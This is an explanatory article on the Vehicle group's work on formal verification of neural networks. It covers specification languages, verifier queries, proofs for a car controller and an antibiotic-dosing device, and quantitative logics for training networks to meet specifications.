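# Robert Atkey and the Vehicle group on formally verified machine learning as a route to AI safety

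## The argument and the people who make it

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a computer can check, that a program does what its designers require. The practice is decades old for ordinary software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have been extending it to neural networks, the trained numerical models that now help steer vehicles and advise pilots.

Robert Atkey, a programming-language researcher at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, belongs to a small group who argue that a neural network inside a larger program or machine should come with a precise specification of what it must do and a proof that it does it. Their main product is Vehicle, a language for writing such specifications. This is AI safety in a fairly narrow sense, where the typical danger is that a trained component misbehaves on an input nobody had tried, and a car leaves the road or a medical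 device gives the wrong dose.

### The people

Four names recur in the papers. Atkey is a senior lecturer whose research, according to the University of Strathclyde's staff page *Dr Robert Atkey*, is "on the design and analysis of programming languages". Atkey has worked on type systems that track how much of a resource a program uses and, in 2013 and 2014, on a commercial tool that finds concurrency bugs in Java programs. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, a professor at Heriot-Watt and Southampton universities, founded Heriot-Watt's Lab for AI and Verification in 2019. Matthew Daggitt, now at the University of Western Australia, wrote a Cambridge doctorate on guarantees for network routing protocols. According to the team page of AISEC, an earlier project of the group, Daggitt has run the standard library of Agda, a proof-checking language, since 2017. Wen Kokke worked on session types, which describe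 how programs communicate, and is now at the software firm Well-Typed.

They first tried to verify neural networks using refinement types, in *Neural networks, secure by construction* (Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020). A refinement type is an ordinary programming type with a condition attached, such as "integers greater than five", which a general-purpose solver checks automatically. The solvers did not scale to the sizes that neural networks need. AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction), a project funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, started in September 2020, according to the University of Edinburgh's project page *AISEC*. Under that grant, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced the new language, which passes the hard numerical checking to specialised tools. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues set out the general method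 in an invited paper at the 2025 FSCD conference, also titled *Vehicle*. Komendantskaya and Atkey now lead "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists as an active project. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funder that has committed £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme. It asked this strand of researchers to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write models of the world, specifications and proofs.

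Nearly all of this is joint work, which limits what can be said about Atkey in particular. In a note on contributions to the 2025 paper, Daggitt and colleagues credit the ideas and analysis to Daggitt, Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya, and the programming mainly to Daggitt and Kokke. Atkey's research statement on the Strathclyde page dates from about 2016, before the neural network papers, and the 2026 talks listed there concern category theory, proof theory and the tracking of data through programs. Atkey appears to have published no talk, post or interview giving a personal view of AI safety. Komendantskaya made the case alone in an invited 2025 paper, but otherwise the argument is best read as the group's.

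### Functions, specifications and proofs

A neural network computes a function that takes a list of m numbers and returns a list of n numbers, written f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. In the group's standard example, the network steers a car by taking two readings from a position sensor and returning a change in the car's sideways velocity. A classifier of handwritten digits takes the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28 image and returns ten scores, one for each digit.

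The network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function, and repeats this over several layers. Training means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. This produces a great many weights but no explanation of what they do. A programmer can read ordinary code piece by piece, but Daggitt and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a network does not split into parts that each handle a recognisable sub-task.

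A specification states, in a formal language, what a component must do on every permitted input. The oldest benchmark in the field, an aircraft collision-avoidance system named ACAS Xu, has good examples. Its network takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder and chooses one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote down nine requirements, one of which is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form of such requirements:

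for all x, if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

Here P picks out the inputs in question and Q the acceptable outputs.

Testing means running the network on some inputs and checking the outputs. It can show that a requirement fails, but a pass covers only the inputs tested. Even if every pixel in the digit images could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. Smarter testing searches for bad inputs instead of sampling, but it has the same limit. A slide from a talk on the Maynooth University website (2026) reads, "Not finding a counterexample does not mean there is none!" A proof covers every x that satisfies P, including those between the tested points.

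The group relies on two kinds of proof tool with nearly opposite strengths. One kind, the network verifier, automatically searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, and either finds one or proves that none exists. According to Daggitt (2026), *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, researchers began building such tools in earnest around 2016. Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses, turns the network and the requirement into a large set of mostly linear inequalities and splits the problem into cases wherever the network's response bends. Some other verifiers approximate how whole regions of inputs pass through the layers. They are faster, but a requirement they fail to prove may still be true.

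An interactive theorem prover, such as Agda or Rocq, is a program in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. It is well suited to reasoning about software, physics and unlimited time. For example, one can prove that a car which is safe at one moment is safe at the next, and conclude that it is safe forever. It is poorly suited to verifying neural networks. Daggitt and colleagues put the largest network verified purely inside a theorem prover, as of 2025, at a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers had by then handled networks with millions of neurons.

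### Robustness, and what data cannot settle

In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to an odd weakness in accurate image classifiers. Changes to an image too small for a person to see could alter the network's answer, so that a car's vision system might, for example, miss a pedestrian. Robustness is the requirement that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Around a given input x₀ it reads:

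for all x, if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ.

The vertical bars denote distance, for instance the largest change in any single pixel. People choose both ε, the largest disturbance that counts as small, and δ, the most the output may move in response.

The words "for all x" make the formula cover every point within ε of x₀, whereas a data set contains only x₀ and finitely many other points. Suppose a network has one input, and its training examples specify an output of 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. A function f that is 0 everywhere fits both examples perfectly. So does a function g that is 0 at both points but has a narrow spike between them, reaching 1 at x = 0.05. With ε and δ both set to 0.1, f is robust around 0 and g is not, but the examples give no reason to prefer f.

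Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, concludes that robustness is a property "neural networks cannot learn from data alone", and that specification is therefore inevitable. The first claim is slightly too strong if taken literally. Training might still produce f, perhaps because the method happens to favour smooth functions, and more data would rule out some of the spikes. But the data does not determine whether the network is robust, so anyone who needs robustness has to specify it. Even adversarial training, the usual remedy, requires an informal specification. It adds the worst disturbed versions of each example to the training set, and computing them requires first deciding how large a disturbance to allow and what the output should do.

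### The case in four premises

Put together, the papers argue from four premises:

1. A neural network in safety-critical software takes on that software's duty to meet specifications.
2. Training on data does not ensure that the network has the required properties.
3. One specification, in units that people understand, should drive the training, the verification and the proof about the system, because three hand-written versions may disagree.
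4. A proof about the network, joined to a proof about its surroundings, gives a guarantee about the whole system.

Atkey is a co-author of papers that make each of these claims.

The claim about duty is a norm, and the group state it more than they defend it. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, write that networks are becoming ordinary software components and so "inherit the specification and verification obligations" of conventional code. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023), in *The Vehicle Tutorial*, hold that learned components of safety-critical software must be verifiably safe. The duty is hard to dispute when a network replaces a hand-written controller that somebody had already proved safe, which is how the group's car example arose. It is less obvious elsewhere, because much safety-critical engineering has always relied on testing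 and failure statistics, and a network might meet that standard without any proof.

The group's evidence on training goes beyond robustness. Daggitt and colleagues observe that conventional software is usually more or less correct by the time anyone tries to verify it, whereas networks often have not learned the property in question. In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues had said more bluntly that a network trained by traditional methods is "highly unlikely to satisfy the required specifications". If so, a verifier on its own will mostly find that networks fail their specifications, and the specification has to be part of the training as well. Training this way still doesn't guarantee that the network meets the specification, so the verifier has to run afterwards.

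The worry about disagreeing versions comes from current practice. Training frameworks, verifiers and theorem provers each have their own input format, so people write the specification three times and judge informally that the versions mean the same. The versions might easily differ, because even robustness has more than one common definition. The formula above limits how far the output moves, while classification robustness requires that the top-scoring label stay the same. Suppose a classifier gives two labels scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and δ is 0.05. A disturbance that swaps the scores moves each by only 0.02, so it satisfies the formula but violates classification robustness because the label changes. A team could train for one definition and verify the other without noticing. Cordeiro and colleagues, whose paper Atkey did not co-write, report that the literature already contains mismatches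 between training and verification objectives, even for simple robustness properties. Komendantskaya led a project with David Aspinall of the University of Edinburgh, and its summary on Imperial College London's website describes even the encoding of robustness as "fraught with difficult choices and pitfalls".

Human units matter because somebody has to check the specification. An engineer who knows cars but not machine learning can check a condition stated in metres, but networks usually handle rescaled numbers with no units. Verifier formats are also long-winded. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line robustness formula becomes a couple of thousand lines for an image classifier. A single specification can still be wrong, and then the training, the verifier and the theorem prover will all rely on the same mistake. The group's bet is that people will scrutinise one readable statement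 more than three unreadable ones, which seems right.

The joining of proofs is easiest to see in the notation of Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, another paper without Atkey. Let N be the network, S the conventional software around it, and W the world model, a mathematical description of the environment. The whole system is then W(S(N)). To prove a system property Φ, such as "the car never leaves the road", one looks for a network property ψ and proves two statements:

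ψ(N)

for all f, if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

A verifier proves that the network N has the property ψ. A person uses a theorem prover to show that Φ(W(S(f))) holds for any function f with that property, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Substituting N for f gives Φ(W(S(N))).

The argument is logically valid, so any weakness must lie in its premises. Someone has to find a ψ that is weak enough for a real network to satisfy but strong enough to keep the system safe, and the conclusion holds only for the world as W describes it. The two-part proof can cover the system's entire running time. Automatic tools for whole systems usually cannot, because they work out which states a system can reach within a limited number of steps and slow down badly as that number grows.

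### Components with a definable task

All of this assumes a component whose task someone can define. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the method applies where a suitable specification is available, and so does not easily extend to language processing or computer vision. Specifying that a network must recognise pedestrians would require a formal definition of the images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the common substitute is to draw a small region around each training image and state requirements for that region, usually robustness. This is useful, but a robust network can still give the wrong answer throughout a region.

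The group's early plans were wider than its later applications. AISEC's description of its aims named autonomous vehicles and chatbots as the two application areas. It also anticipated safety policies for all working AI systems, and referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The applications that Daggitt listed in 2026 are a drone controller, a drug-delivery system and a detector of network intrusions. Daggitt also uses the phrase "AI agents", for example in the talk abstract published as the Topos Institute's *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (2025), but there it means trained networks acting in an environment that someone has modelled, not assistants built on large language models. The group do not offer a proof that a large language model is safe. Even for cars, Daggitt and colleagues suggest building the system so that one can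 prove the safety-critical part, such as staying on the road, and leave the network free to optimise the rest.

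## From one specification to a proof about the whole system

Joining a proof about a network to a proof about its surroundings takes a step beyond the two-part argument, because other software rescales the network's inputs and often converts its output. The engineer and the verifier therefore work with different numbers.

### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

In their 2025 paper, Daggitt and colleagues describe the rescaling with two functions. The embedding e turns a real-world quantity, such as a position in metres, into the network's input. The unembedding u turns the network's output back into a real-world quantity. The rest of the system therefore uses u∘N∘e, which applies e, then the network N, then u.

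This calls for an extra property. Let χ be a condition on the combination, stated in human units, while the network property ψ concerns the rescaled numbers. The proof of the system property Φ then has three lemmas:

1. For all h, if χ(h), then Φ(W(S(h))). Any component that satisfies χ keeps the system safe.
2. For all g, if ψ(g), then χ(u∘g∘e). Any network that satisfies ψ yields such a component.
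3. ψ(N). The trained network satisfies ψ.

Substituting N for g, and then u∘N∘e for h, gives Φ(W(S(u∘N∘e))), which means that the whole system is safe. A theorem prover is well suited to proving the lemma about the surroundings, and a network verifier to proving the lemma about N.

Neither verifiers nor theorem provers are well suited to proving the lemma that links ψ to χ. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, or about discrete inputs. In a theorem prover, the user would have to write ψ by hand, and ψ may involve tens of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

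Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "yes" or "no", which the software encodes as 0 or 1. An exact query would treat the two values as separate cases, but every extra case makes verification take much more computation. The usual shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1, so the verifier must also consider meaningless inputs such as 0.97.

With Vehicle, a person writes χ, e and u, and the compiler works out ψ. The link between them then depends on the compiler being correct, so nobody has to prove it again for each project.

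### Keeping the car on the road

The car example adapts a problem that Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore published in 1990. According to documentation from Imandra, a firm that makes a theorem prover, the vehicle in that version starts at (0, 0, 0) and never strays more than 3 units from the centre line. Daggitt and colleagues replaced the original hand-written controller with a three-layer network.

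The road runs from −3 to 3. The car has a sideways position p and a sideways velocity v, and a cross-wind w pushes it. At each time step the wind shifts by at most 1, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. If y is the previous sensor reading and x the current one, the model updates as follows:

- new wind: w′ = w + (shift)
- new position: p′ = p + v + w′
- new reading: x = p′ + (sensor error)
- new velocity: v′ = v + c(x, y)

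Here c is the controller. The condition χ that it must satisfy is:

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

The term 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is a forecast of the car's next position if it repeats its last movement. The controller's correction has to bring that forecast to within 1.25 of the centre line. For example, if the readings are 1 and then 2, the forecast is 3, right at the edge, so the controller must return a value between −4.25 and −1.75.

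The proof that this is enough tracks p + v + w, the car's position after the next step if the wind holds steady. Suppose the car is on the road and |p + v + w| < 2. The wind can add at most 1, so |p′| < 3 and the car is still on the road. Both readings are then within 3.25 of the centre, so the condition on the controller applies.

It remains to show that the bound of 2 holds again after the step. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new value of the sum is

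p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + c(x, y).

The readings differ from the true positions by at most 0.25. Replacing 2p′ with 2x changes the sum by at most 0.5, and replacing p with y changes it by at most 0.25. Therefore

|p′ + v′ + w′| < 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.

If position, velocity and wind all start at zero, the bound holds at the start and, by induction, at every later step. 1.25 is the largest number for which this argument works. With 1.5, for example, the last line would give 2.25 and the induction would fail. Somebody who understands the car has to find a number like this, and Vehicle doesn't help with that.

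Reachability tools, which verify whole systems automatically, don't require such an insight, but their guarantees usually extend to a few hundred steps at most, according to a 2026 paper by Daggitt and colleagues. Samuel Teuber, a co-author of that paper, had earlier obtained guarantees for unlimited time with other colleagues, but they had to join the network proof to the system proof by hand on paper.

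### From metres to verifier queries

The Vehicle specification for the car takes about twenty lines. It declares a network with two inputs and one output, gives the rescaling (x + 4)/8, and states the condition on the controller in metres. It ends with the line `safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x`. The user supplies the file containing the trained network only when running the tool.

Let x₀ and x₁ be the rescaled readings and y₀ the network's output, which needs no conversion. Undoing the rescaling gives x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 2x − y becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. The condition on the controller is now

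2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ < 5.25.

There are two ways to violate this, and Vehicle generates a query for each:

- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75
- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25

Both queries also limit x₀ and x₁ to the permitted range. For each query, Marabou looks for values in that range at which the network's output y₀ makes the inequality true. Any solution is an input on which the controller breaks its condition. If neither query has a solution, the condition holds for every permitted input.

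Suppose a badly trained network returns −1 when x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.625. Then 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ is 12 − 5 − 1 = 6, which is over 5.25, so Marabou can report a counterexample. Vehicle converts it back into metres so that an engineer can use it. The readings were 1 and then 2, and the controller corrected by only 1 when it needed to correct by more than 1.75.

This algebra is easy to do by hand for the car. For larger specifications, the compiler uses Gaussian and Fourier–Motzkin elimination, standard methods for removing variables from systems of equations and inequalities. It also has to stay fast when a network has tens of thousands of inputs. In a 2026 talk, Daggitt called the task "surprisingly challenging" and presented the current algorithm as partial.

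Vehicle's types catch some mistakes before any of this begins. A type records what kind of value something is, and in Vehicle it also records the size of a tensor (a list or grid of numbers), so the compiler rejects a specification that refers to a third sensor reading when the network takes only two.

Vehicle also uses its type checker to explain to users why it rejects some specifications. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so a specification cannot multiply one sensor reading by another. Marabou also cannot handle alternating quantifiers, as in "for every x there is a y such that...", which would require a search inside a search. Some of the group's specifications run to more than 300 lines, so a rejection without an explanation would be of little use. To find the cause, the compiler checks the types a second time, under rules that track where non-linear terms and quantifiers enter.

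None of this lets Vehicle verify anything that Marabou cannot, as Daggitt and colleagues stressed in 2025. By 2026 the language could express non-linear specifications, but the existing solvers for them did not yet work with VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the shared format for verifier queries.

### Carrying the result into a theorem prover

Daggitt and colleagues think it is infeasible to put the network, the specification and the proofs inside one theorem prover. PyTorch, a standard training library, has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in theorem provers supported three. Theorem provers also have no connection to training libraries or to the special hardware that many controllers run on.

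Vehicle instead exports the network as a name with a type and no definition, and the verified property as an assumption about it. *Exporting to Agda*, a chapter of the group's tutorial, shows the procedure for the car. One command verifies the network and stores the result, and another generates an Agda file that the larger proof can import. The file supplies the condition on c that the induction needs.

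If somebody retrains the network, the old proof could still appear to hold. Vehicle guards against this by storing the network file's location and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The proof fails if the file no longer matches the stored hash. Agda users recheck their proofs several times a minute, so running Marabou each time would be impractical, but comparing hashes is quick.

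Vehicle could already export specifications to the theorem prover Agda. The 2026 paper, which Atkey did not co-write, also adds exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car theorem in all four provers. Each prover needed fewer than 1,000 lines of new compiler code, compared with about 60,000 lines of Haskell for Vehicle's links to training and verification tools.

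The choice matters because theorem provers' mathematical libraries differ widely. Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, so the export uses fractions, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. Rocq has extensive libraries for calculus. Only the Agda and Rocq exports connect to the stored verification result, so in Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, someone who retrains the network has to remember to verify it again.

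### A controller for drug doses

The car moves in discrete steps, and Daggitt and colleagues call it a toy example. Their 2026 case study, a device that gives the antibiotic vancomycin, is more demanding. A neural network chooses each dose from the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The group used Vehicle to train the network from the specification and Marabou to verify it.

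The system property is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit, at any future time. A dose D, given at time 0, produces the concentration

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak and then decays. The network property is that the concentration at the time of a dose, plus the peak that the new dose will cause, stays within the limit.

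For instance, the generated Rocq file has kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. A dose D then peaks at about 0.0415 × D, so a patient whose concentration is already 20 may receive at most about 240. (An example command in the paper has the two rates the other way round. The Rocq argument works for both, but Marabou's result holds only for the values the user supplied.)

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. The device never gives a dose before the previous one has peaked, so the contribution of all earlier doses is falling when a new one arrives. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most what they contributed at that moment, and the new dose contributes at most its peak. The network property bounds the sum of these two amounts.

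The time of the peak involves a logarithm and may be irrational, so Marabou uses fractions slightly above and below the exponentials. Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

The theorem rules out overdoses but not underdoses. A network that gave almost nothing would satisfy it, and the patient's infection would go untreated. The theorem also rests on a simple model of the patient:

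- The body behaves like a single volume of blood, with known and constant rates of absorption and elimination.
- The device knows the concentration exactly. There is no sensor error, as there is for the car.
- Doses come at regular intervals, and the starting concentration is within the limit.
- The other four inputs stay fixed during treatment and lie in set ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89.

Some of these, such as the interval between doses, are easy to enforce, but others are not, because a patient's kidneys may well get worse during treatment and change the elimination rate. The study is good evidence that the method can handle continuous systems, but justifying use of the device would take much more evidence.

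### What the proof takes on trust

The theorem prover checks every step of the reasoning about the car or the patient, but it accepts the network property without checking it, because Vehicle reports a stored result. The hash shows that the network file has not changed, but not that the result was right. If Marabou has a bug or Vehicle mistranslates the specification, the final theorem may be false, and the theorem prover will not detect the error.

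The group plans to use proof certificates to catch errors in the verifier. When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. When it finds none, it can record why each case is impossible, typically by showing how to combine the inequalities into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. A small program can then check this certificate without repeating the search. Marabou already produces such certificates, but its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a separate checker written in Imandra uses exact arithmetic but is slower. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues expected certificates to be easy to integrate into Vehicle, but still listed this as future work.

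The group have partly addressed errors in translation. By 2025 they had used Agda to prove that Vehicle's translations into training objectives and into verifier queries are sound, and that the two agree "in some general sense". They had not done the same for the export to theorem provers. The 2026 paper adds a written proof that one stage of the export preserves meaning, assuming that the type checker and some other parts work correctly. Daggitt and colleagues also argue that mismatches are unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. That is reasonable, but the Agda proofs presumably cover a mathematical model of the compiler, not its tens of thousands of lines of Haskell.

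The dosing study has a small mismatch of a different kind, in that the exported property, as printed, is not quite the one the theorem requires. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification, though they note that the original properties suffice for the theorem. In the adapted version printed in the paper, a patient within 1% of the limit receives a dose above zero and below 0.001. A patient exactly at the limit would then exceed it by up to about 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant.

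Arithmetic is a bigger problem. Vehicle and Marabou treat the network as a function on real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. This means the order of operations can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (10,000 − 10,000) + 1 is 1, but 10,000 + (−10,000 + 1) is 0, because −9,999 rounds to −10,000. The standard file format for networks doesn't fix the order, and it may differ between hardware. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap.

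This gap has already caused failures. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found floating-point counterexamples to properties that real-number verifiers had certified. Verifiers also make the opposite error, reporting counterexamples that the running network does not have. A proof certificate would not help with either error, since it would certify the same idealised network.

For the car, one could verify a slightly stronger condition, with 1.24 in place of 1.25, leaving a margin of 0.01 for rounding. This would also require a proof that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01 on the hardware in question. General software verifiers can analyze floating-point code directly, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools have difficulty with code on the scale of neural networks. Daggitt and colleagues called the problem open in 2025. Teuber and two other colleagues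 published a paper that year on guaranteeing safe control under finite precision, so people close to the group are working on the problem. The 2026 case studies still assume real numbers.

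## Training a network to meet its specification

The proofs for the car and the drug-dosing device both assume a network that already has the required property, and training on data alone rarely produces one. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier on ordinary examples, and it labelled 97.6% of the test images correctly. They then used Marabou to check whether the correct label would still score highest if each pixel could change by up to 0.2. Marabou found a counterexample for every image they checked.

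Property-driven training aims to make a network meet its specification by including that specification in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. If the verifier still finds counterexamples, developers train the network again.

### From a formula to a loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step the training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A specification is either true or false, so it gives no such direction. A differentiable logic translates the specification into a number that measures how false it is.

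The simplest to follow is DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019. It has three main rules:

- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which a exceeds b
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either is zero

Take the car again. Its controller c must keep d = c(x, y) + 2x − y between −1.25 and 1.25, so the loss is

max(d − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − d, 0).

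The badly trained controller returned −1 for readings of 1 and then 2. This makes d equal to 2 and the loss 0.75. If training lowers the output to −1.5, the loss falls to 0.25, and at −1.75 it reaches zero.

"For all" is harder, because nobody can add up the loss over infinitely many readings. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from some permitted input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the loss worse, pulling it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the worst input found, which may not be the worst there is. For each training example, the total to minimise is

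prediction loss + λ × (largest specification loss found near the example).

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the specification relative to accuracy on the data. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found that λ was difficult to tune and had a large influence on the results.

Vehicle generates the specification loss automatically. According to Daggitt and colleagues, its compiler uses the conditions on the inputs to define the range to search and turns the conditions on the outputs into the loss. In 2025 Vehicle offered DL2 and four fuzzy logics, which grade truth from 0 to 1. With a few lines of Python, a user can apply the loss during normal training or afterwards to adjust a finished network.

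### Three problems with existing logics

Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the network satisfies the specification. Capucci and colleagues reply that this is of little use, because in practice the loss is never exactly zero, and the theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.01 or 5. The car's loss does reach zero for a given pair of readings, so "never" is slightly too strong. But the theorem requires zero loss at every permitted input, and training evaluates the loss at only finitely many.

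They also object to yes-or-no verdicts. Two almost identical networks can fall on either side of a robustness limit, and ordinary logic gives them opposite verdicts. Their main thesis is that verification of machine learning "should be founded on a quantitative reconception of logic". This is convincing for training, which needs a measure of whether the network is getting closer to its specification, but less so for the final proof. The car's induction works with a bound of 1.25 and fails with 1.26, so the proof needs a yes-or-no answer about whether the network meets the bound.

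The most obvious translation of "and" and "or" causes another problem. If larger numbers mean "more true", then "A and B" should be as true as the weaker of the two, which is the minimum, and "A or B" should be the maximum. If A is 2 and B is 0.5, the minimum is 0.5, and a small change to A doesn't affect it, so training gets no signal about A.

Péter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas showed in 2020 that there is no perfect replacement. They considered three desirable features of a connective:

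- Idempotent: "A and A" has the same value as A.
- Associative: the grouping in "A and B and C" makes no difference.
- Shadow-lifting: raising either operand always raises the result.

No connective has all of these properties. The minimum is not shadow-lifting, and addition is not idempotent. The average is not associative, since averaging 0, 0 and 1 in pairs gives 0.5 if one starts with the two zeros but 0.25 if one starts with the last two numbers.

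Suppose a connective ∘ had all the features, and let c = a ∘ b for two different numbers a and b. Then a ∘ c = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b. Raising the second operand always raises the result, so c must equal b. The same argument applied to the first operand shows that c equals a. Hence a = b, which contradicts the choice of two different numbers.

Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity, so regrouping the parts of a specification can change its loss without changing its meaning. Capucci and colleagues gave up idempotency instead.

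### A soft "and"

Their quantitative linear logic, or QLL, gives each statement a value from 0 to infinity. For "and" it uses the harmonic p-sum:

(a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p)

The user chooses p, the hardness. For the values 2 and 0.5, p = 1 gives 1/(0.5 + 2) = 0.4 and p = 4 gives about 0.4995. As p grows, the result approaches 0.5, the smaller of the two values.

Unlike the minimum, this responds to both operands. At p = 1, a small increase in the 0.5 raises the result by 0.64 times as much, and a small increase in the 2 raises it by 0.04 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the weaker condition but still takes the other into account. At p = 4 the second figure is only about 0.001, so with a high p the larger operand has almost no effect on training, much as with the minimum.

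The drawback is that the value of "A and A" is only 2^(−1/p) times the value of A. This factor is 1/2 at p = 1 and about 0.84 at p = 4, and it approaches 1 as p grows.

To get a loss, one takes minus the logarithm of the value. A value of 1 becomes a loss of 0, while 2 becomes about −0.69 and 0.5 becomes about 0.69. The soft "and" of two losses a and b is then

(1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

an operation that machine learning already uses widely. Capucci and colleagues think a logic for training should be built from such operations. The negative losses turn out to matter a good deal in practice. The DL2 loss is flat at zero wherever a condition holds, whereas a QLL loss keeps falling as the margin of safety grows.

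### Proofs that have degrees

In QLL, proofs as well as statements have degrees. In fuzzy logics, only statements do, and a proof is either valid or invalid. Each rule of inference in QLL combines the degrees of its premises by arithmetic, and a statement's degree of provability is that of its best proof. For example, if B follows from A to degree 0.5, and C follows from B to degree 0.5, then C follows from A to degree at least 0.25. QLL builds on linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic restricts the copying and discarding of assumptions, which suits a system where "A and A" differs from A.

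A standard test of a new logic is cut elimination, the property that any proof can be rewritten without intermediate lemmas. Capucci and colleagues prove this for QLL and show that the rewriting never lowers a proof's degree. It follows that a contradiction has degree 0. They also show that as p grows, QLL approaches a hard version that agrees with a standard form of linear logic.

They report that Janis Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised QLL in Rocq, adapting Olivier Laurent's existing formalisation of linear logic. The new formalisation uses a separate function to compute the degree of each proof, and adds a part about degrees to Laurent's cut-elimination argument. It belongs to a wider effort to give such logics rigorous foundations, which includes *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* by Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026).

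The adequacy theorem connects all this to training. Fix a network, a labelled example and one input x near it. Take the label and the network's outputs at x as axioms, each with its own degree. Then for any specification φ built from them, and any p,

e^(−loss of φ) = the degree to which φ is provable.

Reducing the loss from 2 to 1 therefore raises the degree of provability from about 0.14 to 0.37. Every loss value has a logical meaning here, whereas only zero had one in DL2, and reducing the loss always improves satisfaction in a defined sense. Capucci and colleagues call this the first quantitative adequacy theorem for a differentiable logic.

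The match is partly to be expected, since QLL computes its degrees with the same arithmetic as the loss. The main achievement is showing that arithmetic suited to training also supports a well-behaved proof system, which the no-go result gave some reason to doubt.

A more practical limitation is that the degrees don't always match a verifier's verdict. Suppose a specification is "A or B", and the network violates both with a loss of 0.5 each. At p = 1 the soft "or" has a loss of −log(e^(−0.5) + e^(−0.5)), or about −0.19. A negative loss should mean the specification is met, but both conditions are false. At p = 10 the loss is about 0.43, which has the right sign. Flinkow and colleagues prove that the sign is always right in the limit of infinite hardness, but they have no bound linking the soft loss to the verdict.

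The theorem also covers only propositional specifications. These can include "for all ten labels", which is a long "and", but not "for all images within ε of this one". The search for a bad input happens outside the logic, so the theorem applies only to the input the search finds. Capucci and colleagues hope to add soft quantifiers, interpreted as integrals over the inputs. Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq*, are exploring how to formalise quantifiers of this general kind.

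### Putting the logics to the verifier

Capucci and colleagues report no experiments and refer instead to those of Flinkow and colleagues. They call that evaluation independent, though Capucci and Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers.

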